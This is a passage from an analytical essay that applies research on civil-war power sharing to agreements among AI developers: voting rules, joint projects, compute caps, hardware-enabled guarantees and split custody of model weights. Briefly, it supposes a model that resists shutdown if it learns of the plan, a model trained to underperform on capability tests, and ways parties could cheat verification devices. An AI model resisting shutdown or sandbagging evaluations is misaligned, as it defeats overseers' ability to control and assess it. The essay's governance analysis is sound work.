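| When promises are weak, sharing power works best between sides of similar strength (Wucherpfennig) | Partly | The leaders are close now, but this could change within months. |
| Talks begin when both sides are stuck and suffering (Zartman) | Partly | The rivals still expect to gain from racing, though fear of a catastrophe could bring them to talks. |
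| Long, deadly wars bring enemies to the table (Walter) | Poorly | An AI race could be over before anyone has learned from its costs. |
| Peace lasts longer when a settlement shares power in more ways (Hartzell and Hoddie) | Poorly | The evidence is mixed even for civil wars, and the size of the effect tells developers nothing about their own chances. |

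## Seats, votes and vetoes in joint decisions

Researchers disagree about whether a seat in government helps keep a former enemy at peace. Johnson, in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, thinks they have been treating two different promises as one. Some agreements give rebels a place in a coalition that ends at the first election. Others change the constitution so that the rebels, or the people they represent, keep a share of power whoever wins.

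### Seats that outlast the first election

Johnson collected 124 settlements signed between 1975 and 2015. Several rebel groups can sign the same settlement, so she studied 168 pairs of one government and one rebel group. She counted a conflict as over if the group stopped fighting within six months and stayed inactive for at least five years, which happened in 72 pairs. She then estimated the chance of this outcome in an average conflict, changing only the type of political power sharing.

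| Political power sharing in the settlement | Predicted chance that the conflict ends |
|---|---|
| No power sharing of any kind | 58% |
| Coalition until the first election | 22% |
| Lasting constitutional guarantees | 94% |

A temporary coalition was therefore worse than no power sharing. The lasting guarantees, which included reserved seats, proportional representation in parliament and vetoes over legislation, also made the size of the government's army matter much less. The predicted chance of peace fell quickly as the army grew if there was no power sharing, but with lasting guarantees it was still 91 percent when both the army and the death toll were well above average.

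These estimates are imprecise because only about 22 of the settlements had lasting guarantees. In Johnson's model, such guarantees multiply the odds of ending a conflict by about 14, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 58. Some of the successes are also debatable. Angola's 2002 agreement counts as a success, though the government signed it weeks after its troops had killed the rebel leader, Jonas Savimbi. Mali and Mozambique pass the five-year test, but violence has since returned to both. Still, even an effect at the low end of the interval would be large.

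Such guarantees are hard to obtain. *The end of consociational power-sharing?* (2025) reports that few new and successful agreements of the kind Lijphart recommended have appeared in the past fifteen years, and attributes this to more complex wars and less international support.

### Why the likely loser leaves early

Johnson explains her results by pre-emptive defection, which means leaving an agreement while still strong enough to do so, for fear of losing out later. Disarmament weakens the rebels more than the government, which also has the money and offices that help to win elections. Early in a transition, the rebels may still hope to win. As the vote approaches, they can see more clearly that they will lose and be left with neither weapons nor posts, so if they are going to return to war, they have reason to do it beforehand.

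In Angola in 1992, the two sides were carrying out an earlier agreement on schedule when the first presidential election results strongly favoured the government. Savimbi then went back to war, although the government had apparently kept its promises.

Rwanda and Burundi both have a Hutu majority and a Tutsi minority, but they tried different forms of power sharing. Rwanda's Arusha Accords of 1993 set up a transitional coalition between the Hutu-led government and Tutsi rebels, but didn't guarantee either side a share of power afterwards. The accords collapsed in 1994, and genocide followed. Johnson counts Rwanda as a failure of temporary power sharing, but Hutu extremists in and around the government, who stood to lose power under the accords, were the first to abandon them. They organised the killing before the coalition had begun to work.

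Burundi's first agreement, in 2000, also relied on a transitional government, and the war continued, partly because the largest rebel group had not signed. Agreements in 2003 and 2004 brought that group in and added lasting terms. Tutsis received more seats than their share of the population would have given them, and major laws needed a two-thirds majority in parliament, so a minority with just over a third of the seats could block them. The main rebels were Hutu and could expect to do well in elections, so the guarantees mostly reassured the Tutsis, who were about to lose control of the state.

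Johnson's theory is about rebels, but these two cases suggest more broadly that the side most likely to wreck an agreement is the one that expects to lose the next contest, even if it is in power.

### Including rivals or limiting power

In *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (2016), Gates, Graham and colleagues divide power-sharing rules into three types. Inclusive rules give several groups a part in central decisions, for example through a grand coalition or reserved ministries. Dispersive rules divide power, usually by region. Constraining rules limit what anyone in office may do, through independent courts or guaranteed civil liberties. Using a global dataset, Gates and colleagues found that only constraining rules were linked to a lower risk of civil war. They argue that seats in government mainly protect leaders, whereas courts and rights also protect ordinary people, who then have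 less reason to join a rebellion.

*Safeguarding Democracy* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2017) found something similar for the survival of democracies between 1975 and 2015. Constraining rules helped whether or not a country had recently been at war. Inclusive rules helped only after a conflict, and dispersive rules tended to destabilise post-conflict democracies.

It is unclear how far this applies to peace settlements. Sambanis notes that the three types come more from statistical patterns in 19 institutions than from theory, and that the data include rules that governments ignore. *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* (Strøm, Gates and colleagues, 2017) also finds that constraining rules are comparatively rare in countries with a current or recent civil war. This may be because peaceful countries find it easier to keep their courts independent.

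Most of Johnson's lasting guarantees are inclusive rules in this classification, and they did well in her data. The results can differ because she asked whether the groups that signed a settlement stopped fighting, while Gates and colleagues looked at civil war in general, including in countries with no settlement. A minority veto also fits both descriptions, since it gives the minority a part in decisions and limits what the majority can do. Both results favour protecting a rival against the winner's later decisions, which a temporary cabinet seat does not do.

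### A joint body for AI developers

The leading AI developers could set up a joint body to decide when any of them may train or use a more capable system. For that body, the equivalent of the first postwar election would be the first system that gives its owner a decisive advantage. If members' seats expired then, they would lose their votes just when the owner no longer needed their consent. A developer that saw itself falling behind would do better to leave the body earlier, while its own computers still gave it some leverage.

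Some of the terms would therefore have to bind the owner of a superintelligence. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes one such term, which bars members from making the AI loyal to any single country or person.

How much a seat protects its holder also depends on the voting rule. In a hypothetical body with four members, A has 45 percent of the vote, B has 30, C has 15 and D has 10.

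| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Who can block it alone | Who else can block it together |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Nobody | A with any other member, or B, C and D |
| At least two-thirds | A | B with either C or D |
| More than half, with a veto for A and B | A or B | Nobody |

Under a simple majority, A needs only D's support to overrule B, its main rival. Under the two-thirds rule, A needs either B or both of the small members. B can still lose a vote, but it needs only one ally to stop A. If B had 34 percent and C had 11, the other three members would hold 66 percent, just short of two-thirds, so B could block any decision alone. Negotiators should expect a hard fight over the last few percentage points below one-third.

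Giving A and B each a veto protects both rivals, but it leaves C and D with no influence despite their quarter of the votes. A and B can pass whatever they agree on, and nothing passes without both of them.

The members also have to settle what happens if a vote fails. If they need permission to train a new system, a veto can block training, but if they may train until the body stops them, a member with a veto can keep training whatever the others think. An agreement to stop a race should therefore make training hard to start and easy to halt. For example, it could require two-thirds of the votes to start and more than one-third to stop. Any group large enough to refuse permission could then also withdraw it.

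None of these rules forces A to obey a vote it loses. Roessler and Ohls argue in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* that power sharing depends more on each side's ability to threaten the other than on formal institutions or outside mediators. If they are right, a veto gives B little protection unless B could also punish A for ignoring it.

### How votes worked in Intelsat

Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964, is a precedent for weighted voting over an important new technology. It built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members invested in the system and received votes according to how much they used it, which they initially estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AGI.

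The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules kept it from falling below 50.5 percent, so it could win ordinary votes alone. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least some of the Europeans had to agree. On some of these matters, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them forever, though the United States still needed allies. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

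The United States accepted these limits because it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. The United States depends on its allies even more in AI, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands.

Forethought's 2026 proposal adapts these rules. The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and eight other founding countries would own 15 percent between them. Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

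Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the project but would have no votes. If they bought the full 23 percent and only the remaining 77 percent counted, the United States would hold 67.5 percent of the votes, enough to pass the two-thirds threshold alone. Any four of the nine founders could still stop it, so the founders' consent may be the only real check.

China could join, but not as a founder. Even if it bought the whole 23 percent, the founders would hold 67 percent and could outvote it on everything. With no way to protect its interests in a vote, America's main rival would have little reason to stop racing.

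Intelsat also left out the main rival, the Soviet Union, which launched its own system in 1971. That system remained small and did Intelsat little harm, but a rival left out of an AI project could do far more damage. Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will accept some limits when it works with friends, but weak evidence that it would do so with enemies.

Intelsat also left its permanent terms for later, which would be a problem in AI. The United States obtained favourable terms in the first, interim agreement by promising to renegotiate, and the new agreement in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40 percent. America's allies could safely wait because everyone expected them to catch up in satellite technology. In AI, the leader may pull further ahead, leaving the others with nothing to bargain with when the talks reopen.

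Forethought's draft treaty is also temporary. Its members would replace it within five years of reaching AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By Johnson's reasoning, a member that expected to be weak by then would be tempted to leave early. Keeping all vetoes and limits in force until every member accepts a replacement would reduce that temptation.

### Systems built for shared control

Developers could also build shared control into the AI system itself. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that when rivals cannot easily control one system together, each faces pressure to build its own first and decide how it is used. They suggest designing systems that incorporate the beliefs and values of several users, so that companies and governments have less reason to race.

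Critch and Krueger give an example close to Fearon's problem of two rivals who both expect to win. Two teams each believe that their own approach is safer and more likely to succeed. A trusted third party helps them agree on who would probably win a race, and they merge their projects, with slightly more influence for the likely winner. Critch and Krueger also see a safety benefit, because one group may be willing to risk a catastrophe for its own political aims, but a partner with different aims has no reason to accept that risk.

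Companies that share control of an AI system may break antitrust law or use their combined power against the public. A joint committee can fall into groupthink, or its members can each assume that someone else is watching for danger. Members also need a way to discuss shutting the system down without its knowledge, because it might make itself harder to stop if it learned of the plan.

Six years later, the leading developers still control their models separately, so the idea remains untested between them. Forethought's proposal has a similar aim but relies on ownership and votes, and would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. Shared control would appeal most to a developer that is racing because it fears being shut out, and less to one that wants to rule alone or keep all the profits, since it would have to give up that goal.

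### Deadlock

A body in which many members can block decisions may decide nothing, as Cambodia's two prime ministers found. Some deadlock among AI developers would be harmless or even welcome. If nobody may train a more dangerous system without permission, and the members cannot agree to give it, they all wait. Deadlock is a problem when a decision is urgent, such as how to respond when someone steals a model or when an outsider is about to overtake the members. Members then have a good reason to leave.

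Intelsat dealt with deadlock by lowering the voting threshold after 60 days. Forethought would give other countries real influence over only a few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. Both solutions favour the strongest member, which can wait for the deadline in the first case and make daily choices that leave the others few options later in the second. It would be safer to let a deadline lower the threshold for halting or securing a system, but never for training one.

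### Those without a seat

Members of an agreement may make peace with each other and still face conflict with those they left out. Ottmann (2020), in *Peace for our time?*, followed 65 settlements in Africa and Asia for up to five years. Deaths in fighting between the signatories fell by more than four-fifths over that time, but deaths in fighting with excluded groups fell by less than half.

The terms that helped against outsiders were different from the ones Johnson recommends. Each government ministry that former rebels held was associated with about 15 percent fewer deaths in fighting with excluded groups. Each structural arrangement, such as a parliamentary quota or regional autonomy, was associated with more than twice as many deaths. Ottmann argues that ministers can use state money to pay soldiers and reward supporters, which makes a new rebellion harder to organise, while quotas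 and regional governments spread the money more widely and give new challengers room to organise. The estimate for structural arrangements is shaky because only 19 of the settlements had any. Still, a designer should expect some tension between reassuring the signatories and containing everyone else.

Two leading AI developers could likewise form a cartel, which might be stable, and use their joint wealth to buy off or hold down the rest. Forethought's 2026 proposal offers outsiders more. Countries that agree not to train frontier models would receive cheap access to some of the project's models, a combined 10 percent of its equity, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade. The proposal concedes that having such a small group of founders is unjust to most of the world's population.

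Outsiders would still have no vote to enforce these promises, so they would have to rely on a member to insist on them.

### Racing to earn a seat

Giving rebels seats in government may encourage others to take up arms. Mehler and Tull (2005), in *The hidden costs of power-sharing*, argue that when foreign mediators reward African rebels with a share of government, ambitious politicians elsewhere learn that violence is a way into office. Such deals were common enough for these politicians to count on. In *The Local Arena of Power Sharing*, Mehler and Tull found some form of power sharing in 18 of the 19 peace accords signed in Africa between 1999 and 2008.

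Their main example is the RCD, a Rwandan-backed rebel group in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Nearly all its leaders had held senior government posts and wanted to return to power. The Lusaka accord of 1999 promised talks on a new political order in which all participants would have equal status. The RCD then began to split in earnest, and the leaders of the new factions expected places of their own. The group eventually received one of the country's four vice-presidencies. In Chad, the rebel leader Moïse Ketté obtained ministerial rank under a similar deal, then left and founded another rebel movement.

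Mehler and Tull present this as a hypothesis. They do not compare how often rebellions began with and without such agreements, and rebel groups split for other reasons too. The incentive is still plausible, and it could be stronger among AI developers, who can see exactly what a rival had to build before others took it seriously. If seats go to whoever has the most capable models, a company or state just outside the leading group has a reason to race to join it. Intelsat's rule has a similar flaw, because a member gains votes by using the system more. One way other democracies could press the United States for a deal, according to Forethought, is to threaten to build their own AGI and cut corners.

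Mehler and Tull recommend raising the threshold that rebels must pass to join peace talks. That could backfire with AI developers, since a middling developer would know from a published threshold how far it had to race. The founders could instead base each developer's share of the votes on its capacity at a date before their talks became public, so that chips bought afterwards would earn no votes. They could also take votes away from members that train beyond the agreed limits. Frontier training is so expensive that few newcomers could afford to race for a seat.

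However, fixed shares would eventually go out of date. If a member's real strength doubles while its votes stay the same, it will probably demand more or leave, like the rising states in Powell's model. The members could update the shares based on a measure that racing does not quickly raise, such as population, but a developer whose strength comes from its models would gain little from that.

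## Joint control of armies, computing power and model weights

A developer that loses a vote on a joint board can ignore the result if it alone controls the computers. Rebels have a similar worry about a government that alone controls the army, so many settlements also share military power. *Military Power-Sharing and Inclusion in Peace Processes* (Bell, Gluckstein and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes agreements that create one joint force from those that leave several forces in place, sometimes under a nominal common command.

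### One army or several

South Africa merged seven forces into one in April 1994. The white government's army had about 90,000 soldiers, and the forces of four "homelands", territories the apartheid state had set aside for Black South Africans, had 11,000. The African National Congress (ANC) and the smaller Pan-Africanist Congress had about 34,000 guerrillas between them, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Military Reform*. The old army wanted to absorb the others into its own structure, under mostly white officers. Nathan (2019), who had negotiated with the army on the ANC's behalf, recalls in *The Ties That Bind* that the ANC feared a coup by right-wing soldiers.

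Fewer guerrillas joined than were on the lists. By November 1996 about 16,000 had reported for integration, and 4,000 of those chose to leave. But by mid-1995 two former guerrillas were lieutenant-generals and nine were major-generals, so the new government had its own people among the commanders of an army that still consisted mostly of its former enemies. They were probably more valuable to the government than one would expect from their numbers, because other officers would find it hard to plan a coup without some of them noticing.

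The Dayton peace accords, which ended Bosnia's war in 1995, divided the country into a Federation of Bosniaks and Croats and a Serb entity, Republika Srpska, each with its own army. The accords also called for limits on heavy weapons in Bosnia and in neighbouring Croatia and Yugoslavia. USIP's *Agreement on Regional Stabilization* set default limits that would apply after 180 days if talks failed. As a percentage of Yugoslavia's existing weapons, these were 75% for Yugoslavia, 30% for Croatia, 20% for the Federation and 10% for Republika Srpska. Republika Srpska's limit was half the Federation's, but it and its neighbouring ally Yugoslavia could together hold 85%, against 50% for Croatia and the Federation.

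The parties agreed on limits in June 1996 and had removed 6,580 heavy weapons by November 1997, according to OSCE's *Article IV*. Peace Accords Matrix's *General Framework Agreement for Peace in Bosnia and Herzegovina* lists no major hostilities from then until 2005. The peace cannot be credited to the limits alone, because foreign troops stayed throughout. The accords had invited them for about a year, but the European Union still had 7,000 there at the end of 2004.

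Bosnia eventually merged its armies too. Under the plan in the Defence Reform Commission's *AFBIH* (2005), every infantry brigade would contain one battalion descended from each of the three wartime armies, and the country's presidency could command the forces only by consensus. Political conflict continued, and in 2025 a court banned the Serb leader Milorad Dodik from office for six years for defying the foreign official who oversees the peace (Forum of Federations, 2025). By then Republika Srpska no longer had an army he could call on.

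### Whether carrying out military terms keeps the peace

Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, studied 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that shared or divided military power. Peace was significantly more likely to last when the parties carried out these terms in full. They again treat such concessions as evidence of good intentions, because leaders who make them have to compromise on what they fought for and risk a revolt among their own followers.

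The link between merging armies and lasting peace may not be causal. According to the International Peace Academy, most peace agreements that fail do so soon after the signing. Merging armies can take years, so an agreement that collapses in its sixth month will rarely count as fully carried out. Leaders who want peace are also more likely to merge their armies and to stop fighting. And if a merger mainly reveals what the leaders already wanted, as Hoddie and Hartzell's explanation suggests, outsiders who pay for it or push it through may not bring about peace.

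In *From Words to Deeds*, Jarstad and Nilsson (2008) dealt with the problem of timing by counting a term's effect on peace only from the year after the parties carried it out. In their data on agreements from 1989 to 2004, peace lasted longer once the parties had carried out military or territorial terms. Carrying out political terms had no clear effect, which Jarstad and Nilsson attribute to the parties giving up less by doing so.

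Jarstad and Nilsson's estimate is too extreme to take literally. The hazard ratio for completed military terms was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which would mean practically no risk of renewed war. A ratio that small usually means that no case in the group failed, so the model cannot estimate how low the risk really is. The group was also small, since the parties fully carried out only about a third of the military terms. The researchers had no good way to correct for the selection effect. They also did not count terms that let each side keep its own forces, so their result supports mergers like South Africa's but is not evidence for or against separate armies like Bosnia's.

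What an AI developer should agree to also depends on why military terms work. If they work because they require a sacrifice, the developer should reassure its rivals by giving up something valuable. They may instead work because a side with its own soldiers in the army can defend itself, an explanation that Bell and colleagues also trace to Hoddie and Hartzell's 2003 article. In that case, the developer should make sure that it keeps some means of defending itself. Handing all its chips to a rival would be a large sacrifice, but it would leave the developer defenceless.

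### What corresponds to an army

Chips and data centres are the closest match. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for basing rules on them: large training runs use a great deal of power and are hard to hide, governments can restrict sales of advanced chips, and calculations can be counted. In addition, a developer that hands over a chip no longer has it, just like an army that hands over a tank.

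Model weights are different because anyone who holds them can copy them. A developer could contribute its weights to a common pool and secretly keep a copy, and an inspector could never be sure it hadn't. But a very capable model's weights are of little use without enough chips to run it, so control over chips gives some control over weights.

Military and cyber systems run by AI would be the nearest thing to actual weapons. States are unlikely to put these under a rival's command, and an agreement would probably only limit them. Joint control is easier to imagine for chips and model weights, and it could take at least three forms.

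### A joint project

In a joint project, the members would do all their most advanced AI work together. They would first declare their large data centres, then move chips and researchers into the project, stop large training runs elsewhere, and give each member access to the project's models.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list joint control among several ways to stop one state from getting too far ahead. They think it is a lot to ask of governments now but could grow out of smaller arrangements for sharing models. The members would have fewer secrets to protect from each other, though they would still need to check that nobody was running a rival project elsewhere.

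The strongest member would probably want the others to join on its terms, as South Africa's old army did. A weaker member might then do better to ask for a few important jobs, such as running the computers or guarding the weights, than for a large share of the staff. People in those jobs would be among the first to notice if another member tried to take either.

### Matched limits on separate projects

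Under matched limits, each developer would keep its own project, much as Bosnia's entities kept their own armies. The developers would declare their chips, agree on a limit, check each other's compliance and respond if one of them exceeded it.

The two sides could limit the calculations used to train a model, their total computing power, or their models' capabilities. Aarne and Petrie think that a cap on training calculations would be fairly easy to check, but better algorithms would still produce more capable models under the same cap. Suppose that A's algorithms become four times as efficient every year and B's only twice. After two years, A would get four times as much as B out of the same number of calculations. A cap on total computing power would slow A's algorithmic progress by leaving it fewer chips for research, and governments could enforce the cap by tracking chips from the factory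 onwards. A cap on capabilities would address the problem most directly, but a developer could train its model to do badly on the tests.

Two details of Bosnia's arms limits seem worth copying. The parties could count close allies' chips toward each side's limit, so that an American limit also covered computers in friendly countries. They could also agree early on limits that apply if the detailed talks fail, so that neither side could gain time by dragging out the talks.

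### Chips that check or enforce the rules

To check how a rival trains its models, inspectors would normally have to look inside its data centres, where they might learn its secrets. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose having the chips do the checking. Their design, flexHEG, would seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle everything going in or out. The processor could confirm that training a model took fewer than a certain number of calculations without revealing the exact number. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign such statements, so nobody would trust it afterwards. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

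If the devices only reported, their owners could still do what they liked, but the other parties would notice when the reports stopped. The devices could instead enforce rules by blocking forbidden work, and only an agreed group of states could change those rules.

Rivals would also have to trust whoever made the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock itself if the two processors disagreed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate partly so that different parties can make them.

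Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise that such devices could support. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep any state from getting too far ahead, through caps, shared access to the best models, a joint project, or a mutual veto over large training runs. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep advancing but bar it from threatening other states, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The leader would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, but the laggard should be wary of one, because it might be far behind by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared and have little left to bargain with. A sovereignty guarantee therefore leaves Powell's problem of shifting power unsolved.

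In an April 2026 review, Ansari found no working flexHEG device. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that reliably count their own calculations will take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that it will take another 4 years before enough of them are in use. Counting from the date of the review, enough would be in use by late 2031 at the earliest and perhaps not until 2034. If the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are roughly right, these chips will arrive too late for the first agreement.

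Cruder tools already exist. Cloud companies keep billing records, and power meters can reveal a large data centre. Software can recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 chips count their own calculations, though a determined owner could probably interfere with the counters. These tools may be good enough for a government that regulates its own companies, but two hostile states would need more. Ansari argues that chips that show traces of tampering could be enough, as with nuclear inspections, even if the chips cannot prevent it.

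### Split custody

A peace agreement in Mozambique made military orders invalid unless two generals of equal rank, one from each side, had signed them. Split custody would apply a similar rule to an AI system, which would run only if several parties consented. With flexHEG devices, it could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only approved devices can read them.
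2. The parties install a rule on those devices that lists whose signatures they require.
3. When the developer wants to run the model or train it further, each party that agrees signs the request with its own secret key.
4. The device checks the signatures and works for a fixed period, after which the developer has to ask again.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, every approving state must sign a change to the rules, and the rules expire after a period such as three months. A majority can extend the old rules, to keep one state from forcing concessions by withholding its signature. With three states, two could keep the systems running against the wishes of the third. With only two, either could let the rules lapse, but this would stop its own devices as well.

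The same technology could let a state use a model it does not own. The leader would load an encrypted copy onto devices in the laggard's country. The laggard could then use the model in private but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. Because the leader could not take the copy back, this would protect the laggard better than a promise of future access. The arrangement also resembles Fearon's remedy for preventive war, in which a rising state transfers some of its new strength.

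### What a cheat would gain

The designs leave honest parties in very different positions if someone cheats.

| Design | A likely way to cheat | What the other parties still have |
|---|---|---|
| Joint project | Copy the weights or seize the data centres | Any chips and staff that they kept outside the project |
| Matched limits, with devices that report | Train a forbidden model in secret | All their own chips, which they can use to race at once |
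| Matched limits, with devices that enforce | Break the locks on one's own devices | Their own chips, which stay locked until they can change or break the rules |
| Split custody | Extract the weights from a device | Encrypted copies that may need the cheat's signature to run |

Enforcement can leave an honest party in much the same position as rebels who have disarmed. A state that found a way to unlock its own devices could refuse to sign any change to the rules, while everyone else remained bound by the existing ones. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on reports to be more stable, since the other side can respond as soon as it detects cheating.

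A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Let the current balance of power be worth 1 to a state and winning the race be worth W, and count both losing and a catastrophe as 0. If p is the chance that the first side to cheat wins a race that ends safely, and c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, a state keeps to the agreement when

(1 − c) × p × W ≤ 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the first side to cheat wins 75 percent of the time, a catastrophe risk of about 11 percent is enough to deter cheating. If a badly designed agreement raised the cheater's chance of winning to 90 percent, the risk would have to be about 26 percent. If a better design lowered it to 60 percent, cheating would not be worthwhile even if racing were perfectly safe. But a government that valued winning at 3 would still be tempted at 60 percent, unless it put the risk of catastrophe at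 44 percent or more. Good design can therefore deter a state that is fairly content with the current balance, but it may not stop one that strongly wants to dominate.

Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where a brief violation could be decisive, because enforcement would then be safer than reporting. In 2025 they did not find it plausible that a state could win within hours. Training a large new model takes much longer, so reports could reveal it in time. But a thief with enough chips could use a stolen model immediately, which is a reason to keep finished models under split custody even if the devices only report on training.

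Weights are also harder to protect. A state would have to compromise many devices to train a forbidden model, but one might be enough to extract the weights of an existing model. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand finished devices. These tests would have a 63 percent chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 doctored devices and a more than 99 percent chance with 5,000, but only a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single doctored device. Other precautions would help, such as assigning devices to buyers at random, so that a state could not count on its doctored device ending up where the weights are.

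### One prize to seize

A joint project would put the best model, most of the advanced chips and many of the leading researchers in one organisation. A government or faction that seized it might have no serious rival left. With separate projects under matched limits, a coup in one would leave the others intact. A merged army carries a similar risk. Burundi's 2000 agreement tried to reduce it by limiting each ethnic group to at most half of the army, with the stated aim of preventing genocide and coups.

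The members of a joint project could borrow this rule and limit each country's share of the staff who guard the weights or run the computers. This would make a plot by one country's staff harder but would not stop the host government from sending in soldiers. Placing data centres in several countries would help protect against such a seizure. Split custody would also help, because soldiers who captured a building would still lack the other members' signatures. The shutdown switches in Forethought's proposal could stop the computers but could not recover weights already copied.

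Defenders of a joint project can also reply that a race may end with a single prize anyway. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, the winner's laboratory will be just as tempting to a would-be dictator and will have no foreign staff to raise the alarm. This is a good reason to prefer a joint project to a race, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to matched limits, which are meant to keep more than one project going.

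The members could also keep enough chips and staff at home to start again if someone seized the project. Walter's cases suggest that having this way out would make them more willing to join. But the same reserves could support a secret rival project, so the members would have to keep them small and open to inspection. Separate projects under matched limits look like the safer start for rivals who expect the worst of each other. Bosnia shows that a merger can come later, although its armies took about ten years to merge and foreign troops kept the peace in the meantime.

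## Autonomy and shares of the gains

If two rivals keep separate AI projects, the one that falls behind still has to live with the one that gets ahead. After civil wars, a side that expected to stay weaker has often asked for its own region to govern and the income to do so. The 2014 agreement for Mindanao provided both.

### Mindanao since 2014

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) traded its weapons for self-rule. The new region is larger, better funded and more powerful than the autonomous region it replaced, according to ABC News' *Former Muslim rebels lead results in first election* (2026). In return, the MILF's 40,000 fighters were to demobilise, with help to start civilian lives.

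An annex to the agreement gives the region three-quarters of the public revenue from metals mined there and half of the revenue from oil and gas. Mining income is unpredictable, so a 2018 law adds a yearly grant of 5 percent of the national government's net internal revenue.

Troop integration has a longer record under the 1996 agreement with the Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF). *Power Sharing and Power Relations After Civil War* (Hartzell and Mehler, 2019) summarises Rosalie Arcala Hall's study of the 7,500 former rebels and stand-ins who joined mixed units of the army and police. Hall found that these units improved the state's standing in Muslim communities. The MNLF's leaders gave the places to loyal commanders, which strengthened the leaders until their factions quarrelled.

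These terms probably reinforce each other. A regional government with a guaranteed budget can employ former commanders, and villagers have less to fear from an army that includes Muslim soldiers.

The region held its first election in September 2026, after years of delay. Turnout was 84 percent, and two parties linked to the MILF won 31 and 30 of the 80 seats. On 30 October the new parliament chose Abdulraof Macacua, once the MILF's military chief, to lead the region. He beat the MILF's chairman, Murad Ebrahim, by 51 votes to 27. Davao Today's *Parliament elects Macacua BARMM Chief Minister* (2026) traces the split to March 2025, when President Marcos removed Ebrahim as interim chief minister and appointed Macacua.

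Murcia (2026), in *Expert*, reported that about 14,000 MILF fighters had still not gone through decommissioning in October. A political scientist warned there that the peace could still break down unless both sides meet their remaining commitments by June 2028. Marcos and the MILF's leaders have since agreed to finish decommissioning before his term ends (Flores, 2026, *Complete decommissioning of MILF combatants eyed before Marcos’ term ends*). The MILF has not gone back to war, but its chairman has lost the region's top post while thousands of its fighters have yet to disarm.

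### Whether autonomy lasts

The political scientists David Lake and Donald Rothchild doubt that such arrangements can last, according to Wikisum's *Lake and Rothchild*, a set of student notes on a draft of their chapter. Like Hartzell and Hoddie, they treat a concession that requires sacrifice as a sign of good intentions, but a much weaker one if foreign mediators pushed for the concession. Once autonomy is in place, the region and the centre disagree about who controls what, and a national court usually has to decide. That court tends to have ties to the central government, which the majority controls, so the centre usually wins. Eventually the centre reabsorbs the region, or the region resists and the country breaks up.

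Mindanao has shown some signs of the first outcome. In 2024 the Philippine Supreme Court removed the province of Sulu from the region because most of its voters had rejected joining. The ruling had a democratic basis, but it showed that a national court could redraw the region's borders. Marcos's decision to replace Ebrahim also showed how much influence the national government kept during the transition.

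Other researchers disagree about how general the problem is. *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism* (Chapman and Roeder, 2007) found that after wars between rival national projects, partition was more likely than autonomy to preserve the peace. *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Cederman, Hug and colleagues, 2023) argues that critics of autonomy have overstated their case. In its data on ethnic groups since the Second World War, autonomy helped to prevent conflict where there had been none. After a conflict, autonomy could still help if combined with a share of power at the centre, but on its own it might be insufficient and come too late.

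Autonomy can also divide the people who receive it. Hartzell and Mehler report that John Ishiyama studied 53 rebel groups that became political parties and found that territorial power sharing made splits more likely. Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham expected more fragmentation at first but less in the long run, as satisfied groups stop pressing their claims. The contest between Ebrahim and Macacua fits her short-run prediction.

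### Sovereignty whoever leads

In an agreement between AI developers, the equivalent of autonomy is a promise that each side will keep its sovereignty and its own capable AI systems, whoever reaches superintelligence first. Keeping its own systems matters because a state that relied on its rival's systems for defence would be sovereign only as long as the rival allowed it.

Both of Lake and Rothchild's endings are possible here. The leader could in effect reabsorb the laggard by settling every dispute about the agreement in its own favour, using the best systems available to argue and enforce its case. Or the laggard could start a new race with the systems it was allowed to keep. The stricter the limit on those systems, the more likely the first outcome and the less likely the second. Giving the weaker side a vote on how to interpret the limits would help, much as Cederman and colleagues'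 result supports combining autonomy with a share of central power.

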